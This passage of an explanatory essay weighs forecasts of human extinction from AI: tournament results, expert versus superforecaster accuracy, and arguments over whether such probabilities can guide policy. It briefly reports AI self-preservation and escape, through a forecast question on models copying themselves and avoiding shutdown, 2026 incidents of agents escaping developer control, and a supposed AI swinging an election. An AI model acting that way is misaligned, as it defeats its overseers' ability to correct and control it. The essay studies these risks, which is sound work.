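A further test suggests that many of the graduates had no definite small number in mind. When the institute removed the rarest events from its list of examples, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that extinction from AI was as unlikely as anything on the list. Estimates given as percentages can be just as imprecise. Karger mentions Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

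Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. But estimates of extinction from AI can't be checked against a known death rate.

Whether the experts' figures would also fall matters more for the mugging charge, since few people cite college graduates' estimates. Katja Grace, whose survey of AI researchers produced medians of 5% and 10%, replies that a researcher who says 5% is unlikely to mean a minuscule number. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute likewise expects a smaller effect on the XPT's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.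 Both replies are plausible, but a critic answered the employee that the effect could be a hundred times smaller for experts, and a thousand times smaller for superforecasters, and still change their estimates enormously. As of September 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment with either group, so the size of the effect on them was unknown.

### Whose forecasts came true

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on these questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. The typical participant did not beat two very simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's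 forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant's, but it did not clearly beat the rule that trends would continue.

On AI the two groups were not equal. The institute compared the probabilities they had given to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
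| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. On climate technology, the experts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts in both fields had expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so the AI experts' better record may reflect a general optimism among experts about their own technologies as well as superior knowledge.

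The accuracy study gives little reason to think the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction, because it found no link between participants' short-run accuracy and how high they put the long-run risks. The people most and least worried about AI had made similar short-run forecasts, so the results could hardly favour either side. Accuracy on short-run questions, such as how AI will do on a mathematics benchmark, also may not extend to questions about extinction.

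The combined forecasts on the website Metaculus also have a good record in contests. At the time of the XPT, they gave a 1.9% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, five times the superforecasters' median.

### What would change their minds

One objection to the XPT was that participants had spread their attention over too many subjects. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to consider that subject alone. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

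Both sides learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but their estimates barely changed. The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, and several of those who lowered their estimates credited policymakers' new attention to AI rather than anything a sceptic had said. This makes it hard to blame the XPT's result on a lack of time or effort.

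The institute then asked what news by 2030 would change participants' estimates. The question whose answer would bring the two sides closest together was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put the chance of such a finding at about 1%, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Without such a finding by 2030, the concerned group would become less worried. Even so, learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

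Otherwise, different events would change each side's estimate. A long war between major powers would greatly change the concerned group's, perhaps because it would speed up military investment in AI. The sceptics would respond more to an AI that deliberately swung a democratic election, or to signs that a technology capable of killing everyone was coming. Each side also said it would take notice if its own peers changed their minds, but would care much less if the other side did. Progress on most AI capabilities, the easiest thing to measure, would move neither side much.

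Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

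The sceptics thought the danger this century was small, but they did not see that as a reason to ignore it, or think that worrying about it was a mugging. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

### Superforecasters since the tournament

The XPT's forecasts date from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel that it surveys regularly, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with answers from April and May 2026. Panellists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and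 the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. The superforecasters' median forecast is that AI will be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours by 2028, and the experts' is 2030. Both groups see an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work. If that happens, the superforecasters' median year for it is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. Superforecasters no longer look like the group that doubts AI will advance quickly, though this is not a simple reversal because the panel's experts are not the same people as the XPT's.

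People can expect AI to matter more without expecting it to kill everyone. About 70% of the superforecasters think its effect on the United States over the next 20 years will be positive, compared with 58% of the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's next wave, which was about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity, a much broader category than extinction.

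In a survey after the XPT, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The same forecasters' median for extinction from AI without that assumption had been 0.225%, and Hadshar concludes that AGI would more than quadruple their estimate. But the survey question, as she quotes it, did not specify a cause, and superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1% during the tournament. The apparent increase may therefore come largely from the change of question. Superforecasters have clearly become more impressed by AI since 2022, but it doesn't follow that they now think extinction much more likely.

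## Are the probabilities too unreliable to guide policy?

The forecasts differ so widely that a government could find one to support almost any policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should use none of them, because nobody has a sound way to arrive at such figures. They don't object that the numbers are too small. They accept that a 10% chance of extinction within a few decades would make AI a top priority, and that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications. They bring up Pascal's wager mainly against people who treat extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would prevent so many future lives.

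### Reference classes and theories

Most risk estimates are based on past events. A car insurer, for example, looks at accidents among similar drivers. Forecasters call such a set of cases a reference class, and choosing one always involves some judgement. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies superforecasters, points out that a Greek exit from the euro would have had no precedent, but a forecaster could still compare it with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such comparisons in geopolitics. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

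A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, the nearest equivalent is an estimate of how much computing power a human-level system would need, based on guesses about the brain. Even if those guesses were right, the estimate would not show how likely people are to lose control of such a system.

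Even plenty of data may not make an estimate reliable. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which the number of deaths followed a regular statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next fifty years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure seriously, because it extends the trend seven orders of magnitude beyond the data, and a slight curve in the trend could make the probability a thousand times smaller. New weapons could also make the past a poor guide.

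Asteroids are therefore an unusually easy case. A government that demanded evidence of that quality would have no usable estimate for nuclear war or engineered pandemics either, yet governments prepare for both. This shows that a missing reference class is not by itself a reason to do nothing, though it doesn't make the AI estimates any better.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on historical comparisons. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan, introduces their view as the claim that AI is close enough to past revolutionary technologies for us to have a road map. They could reply that history offers general lessons without giving a number, as their 2024 essay allows. But anyone who expects AI to be manageable because electricity was manageable is making a judgement about likelihood, and that judgement depends on the choice of comparison. *AI is not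 normal technology* disputes that choice by asking whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any other technology.

Without a reference class or a theory, forecasters have only their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". A quarter of the AI experts in the XPT put the chance of extinction at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. One of their written reasons was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

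### Could a track record expose an exaggerated risk?

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still deserve trust because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record can't show whether the forecaster exaggerates rare dangers, and they support this with a thought experiment.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. The forecasters can be graded by the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, or by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take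 about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would beat G on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score. They conclude that systematic overestimation of such risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. Each forecaster's score then depends mostly on luck, which swamps the tiny difference in skill. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, because they give identical answers 99% of the time. Write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. On the logarithmic score, F's expected advantage per event is about ε²/4, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4. For 95% confidence, the number of events needed is roughly

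1.645² × (ε²/4) ÷ (ε²/4)² ≈ 10.8/ε²,

or about 110,000. Only some 1,100 of those events have a true probability below 1%, and the rest make no difference to the comparison. The Brier score needs about 80,000 events instead of a trillion.

Catching a serious exaggeration takes fewer than 1,100. The events that G rounds up have an average probability of 0.5%, so G typically overstates the danger by a factor of only two. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million is much easier to expose, even without a rival forecaster. Suppose this person gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If 1% were right, the probability of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, just low enough to reject the forecasts at the usual 5% level. This tests calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur.

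Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a single overall score can hide such an error, because a forecaster who makes it can still outscore others by being slightly more accurate on everyday questions. But checking the low forecasts separately will reveal it. The obstacle is finding 300 comparable events. Nobody has a list of transformative technologies that might have killed everyone, and unrelated events are no substitute. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, we wouldn't believe a forecaster who had predicted every election correctly and then announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. Their argument about scoring therefore adds little to their argument about reference classes.

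Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. Besides the selection effects present in every survey of worried people, they mention two problems with incentives. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages uncertain forecasters to stay near the top of their range. And when a tournament rewards people for predicting each other's answers, the medians from an earlier tournament give everyone an obvious number to copy. Both problems are plausible, but neither shows how exaggerated the estimates are. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they leave these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI.

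### What a government has to justify

Narayanan and Kapoor derive that burden from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They do not object to forecasts of extinction as academic work or as an aid to private decisions. But if a government stops companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, it makes everyone who would have benefited from them worse off. It owes those people a better explanation than "a group of forecasters felt that the risk was 3%."

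This seems to be their strongest point, but it doesn't apply to a donor choosing a charity, and it applies only weakly to a government that funds safety research, because funding restricts nobody. The people exposed to a danger can appeal to the same principle. If a company's managers believe a risk is tiny and so build something that might kill those people, the managers' belief is controversial too.

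An employee of Metaculus defended explicit probabilities in a reply to the essay, arguing that everyone who discusses AI policy makes claims about likelihood, including Narayanan and Kapoor when they call a risk negligible. Vague words for likelihood hide disagreement. When an intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what such phrases meant, their answers differed widely. The employee also cited Metaculus's combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022 while commentators were contradicting each other. The invasion began on 24 February.

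One of the reply's examples shows, probably unintentionally, that putting numbers on beliefs can expose inconsistencies that would go unnoticed in words. A sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million and thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day. If that happened, the sceptic would raise the estimate to 1 in 1,000. But a 1% chance of coming to believe 1 in 1,000 already implies a risk of at least 1 in 100,000 today, ten times the sceptic's stated estimate.

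So explicit probabilities help people reason and argue, but that doesn't make any particular figure well supported. Narayanan and Kapoor say they have no objection in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, and they agree that forecasting works in geopolitics, the field the Ukraine example comes from.

Several readers made the more damaging objection that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would increase it. They recommend policies that help even if the danger is negligible, and one reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if the danger is great. Another imagined reliable news that aliens would arrive in twenty years. We would have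 no reference class or theory for estimating the danger, but hardly anyone would conclude that governments should ignore the aliens.

The objection seems right. An unreliable estimate of 5% is not evidence that the true risk is lower, and a government that leaves AI alone is also acting on a judgement about the danger. But the objection doesn't establish how much a government should do.

Even a reliable estimate might not settle that, as another reader pointed out. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, and a government can then ask how much a deflection programme would reduce that risk. AI has no such baseline, because making a system do what its users want is part of building a good product. A forecaster who says 2% may also be assuming that governments will act. If a government then did less because the number was low, the estimate would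 be wrong.

### Averaging over doubt

Doubt about a low estimate can itself be a reason for concern. Suppose a person thinks there is a 90% chance that the sceptics are right and the risk is one in a million, and a 10% chance that the worried experts are right and it is 3%. The overall probability is

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.03 ≈ 0.003,

or 0.3%. That is thirty times Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000, although the person is 90% sure that the risk is far below it. The same arithmetic applies to someone who takes one of ten parachutes at random, when nine of them fail once in a million jumps and the tenth fails 3% of the time.

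The 10% in the parachute case comes from counting, but with AI the weight given to the high figure is another subjective probability, and it determines nearly the whole result. If the person gives the high figure a weight of 1%, the answer falls to about 1 in 3,300, and at 0.1% to about 1 in 32,000, which is below Buffon's cut-off. An advocate who says "surely you can't be 99.9% certain that the experts are wrong" puts the same kind of pressure on the listener as Bostrom's mugger put on Pascal. The weight needs reasons behind it, because otherwise the average still depends on an unsupported number.

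titotal gives an example of how modesty can mislead. A man called Ed knows nothing about supervolcanoes, and someone asks him how likely Yellowstone is to have a huge eruption in the next fifty years. He thinks 99% confidence that it won't would be arrogant, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer some 700 times too high. He has treated ignorance as a reason to give a substantial probability, and anyone who does that will exaggerate almost every rare danger. Concern about AI can avoid this mistake only if the weight on the high figure comes from arguments and evidence about AI, and not just from a general reluctance to sound certain.

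Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, objects to the averaging itself, arguing that "means are misleading". Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each step towards catastrophe, using a list adapted from Carlsmith's and assuming that artificial general intelligence is invented. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then multiplied one randomly chosen answer for each step, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was at least 50%. A single low answer makes the whole product low, because no other answer can exceed 100% to offset it. Bates prefers to summarise the results with the geometric mean, which in effect averages orders of magnitude and came to 1.6%.

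The method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens. If God tosses a coin and makes either ten billion civilisations or none, the average is five billion, but we shouldn't be surprised to see none. The mean is misleading in that case because the question is whether there are any aliens, not how many there are on average. With AI, the quantity being averaged is already a probability. If a coin toss decides between certain catastrophe and certain safety, the chance of catastrophe is 50%, which is the ordinary mean. The ordinary mean of Bates's simulations was about 9.7%. For the person who is torn between one in a million and 3%, the geometric mean would be about 1 in 360,000, which would badly mislead them if they used it to decide whether to trust the parachute.

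Bates has a better point about planning. If the risk is probably either very low or very high, a policy designed for a middling risk may suit neither case, and it is worth spending a lot to find out which case we are in. But until someone finds out, the ordinary mean is the right probability to act on.

The random picking also assumes that the answers to the steps are unrelated, and Bates concedes that the method is very sensitive to this. The forecaster Nate Silver may have made a similar assumption in 2015, when he gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages in the contest for the Republican nomination, or about 2% overall. Trump won, and titotal suggests that Silver's most likely mistake was to ignore how much surviving one stage raised the chance of surviving the next.

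Bates doesn't think 1.6% is small enough to ignore, and says a 1.6% chance of dying would be a serious reason to hesitate before donating bone marrow to a stranger. So choosing between 1.6% and 9.7% doesn't settle whether the risk is Pascalian. Both figures also depend on guesses by the same 42 people.

Averaging more people's estimates may not make the result more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters could all share the same bias, and Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that averaging can fail even without a shared bias. When experts give a single best guess for some quantity, their errors are often so extreme that adding more experts makes the average worse. But Cooke finds that adding experts improves the average when they give probabilities for the possible outcomes. An estimate that catastrophe is 5% likely is already a probability,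 so the finding casts more doubt on average forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive than on the estimates of extinction.

### The argument since 2024

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor repeat that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe "lack meaningful epistemic foundations", and add that nobody can reliably estimate a policy's effects, or even say whether it would raise or lower the risk. They call catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk because the argument for it depends on assumptions that research might confirm or refute. They want governments to favour policies that do little harm if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong, rather than compare expected costs and benefits. They also want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty and to build resilience, the ability to limit damage when something goes wrong. AI Futures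 Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that one can't separate out a category of speculative risks and then give it low priority.

In 2026, AI agents escaped their developers' control in several incidents. These are evidence about whether companies can control such systems, but they don't supply the missing reference class, so they give no rate from which to calculate the chance of extinction. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking. They now see an urgent need for better ways to control AI agents. But they also think the incidents support their expectation that dangerous behaviour will become obvious while it is still far from causing serious harm. Someone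 more worried could accept the same facts and doubt that the next warning will be as mild. Both sides should change their estimates somewhat in response to the incidents.

Recent arguments about policy often don't rely on probability estimates. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan discuss American export controls on chips and a rumoured order on testing models before release. They consider cyberattacks and biological weapons, and argue that restrictions imposed before any demonstrated harm need a stronger justification. Their argument doesn't use an estimate of extinction risk. On the other side, LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, argues for preparation because there is "a real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years and "profound uncertainty" about its effects. *Radical Optionality*, which makes the same case, adds that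 waiting for the uncertainty to resolve is also risky.

Broughel's *Rules for Robots* has a section telling policymakers to avoid Pascal's mugging. Calling catastrophe "a real possibility" instead of giving a number doesn't fully answer him, because that is still a claim about probability and needs support. But it needs much less support than a figure of 5%, since it is true across most of the range of forecasters' estimates.
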